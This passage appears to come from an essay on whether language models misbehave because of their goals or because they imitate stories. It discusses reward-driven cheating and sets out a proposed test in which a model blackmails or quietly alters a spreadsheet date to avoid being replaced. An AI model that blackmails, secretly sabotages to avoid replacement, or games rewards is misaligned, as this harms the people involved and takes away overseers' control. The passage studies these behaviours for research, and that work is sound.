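Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their stories and documents would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Reward may also shape models more as developers rely on it more. The AI Futures Project cited an estimate that training on problems with checkable answers would grow from 1–10 per cent of computing effort to half by 2026. Its members admit that this share of computing does not measure the training's influence on a model's values. But if they are broadly right, old stories will shape future systems less than they shaped Claude Opus 4, and theories about goals will become more relevant to those systems.

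Researchers could test whether a model blackmails to pursue its goal or to imitate thrillers by varying the incentive and the drama independently. In one version of the blackmail test, the model would learn of its planned replacement from a dull maintenance log and could prevent it by undramatic means, such as quietly changing a date in a spreadsheet. In another, the emails would still reveal the affair, but the replacement would already be irreversible, so blackmail would achieve nothing. A model pursuing its goal should act only in the first version, by changing the date, and a model imitating thrillers only in the second, by sending the threat.
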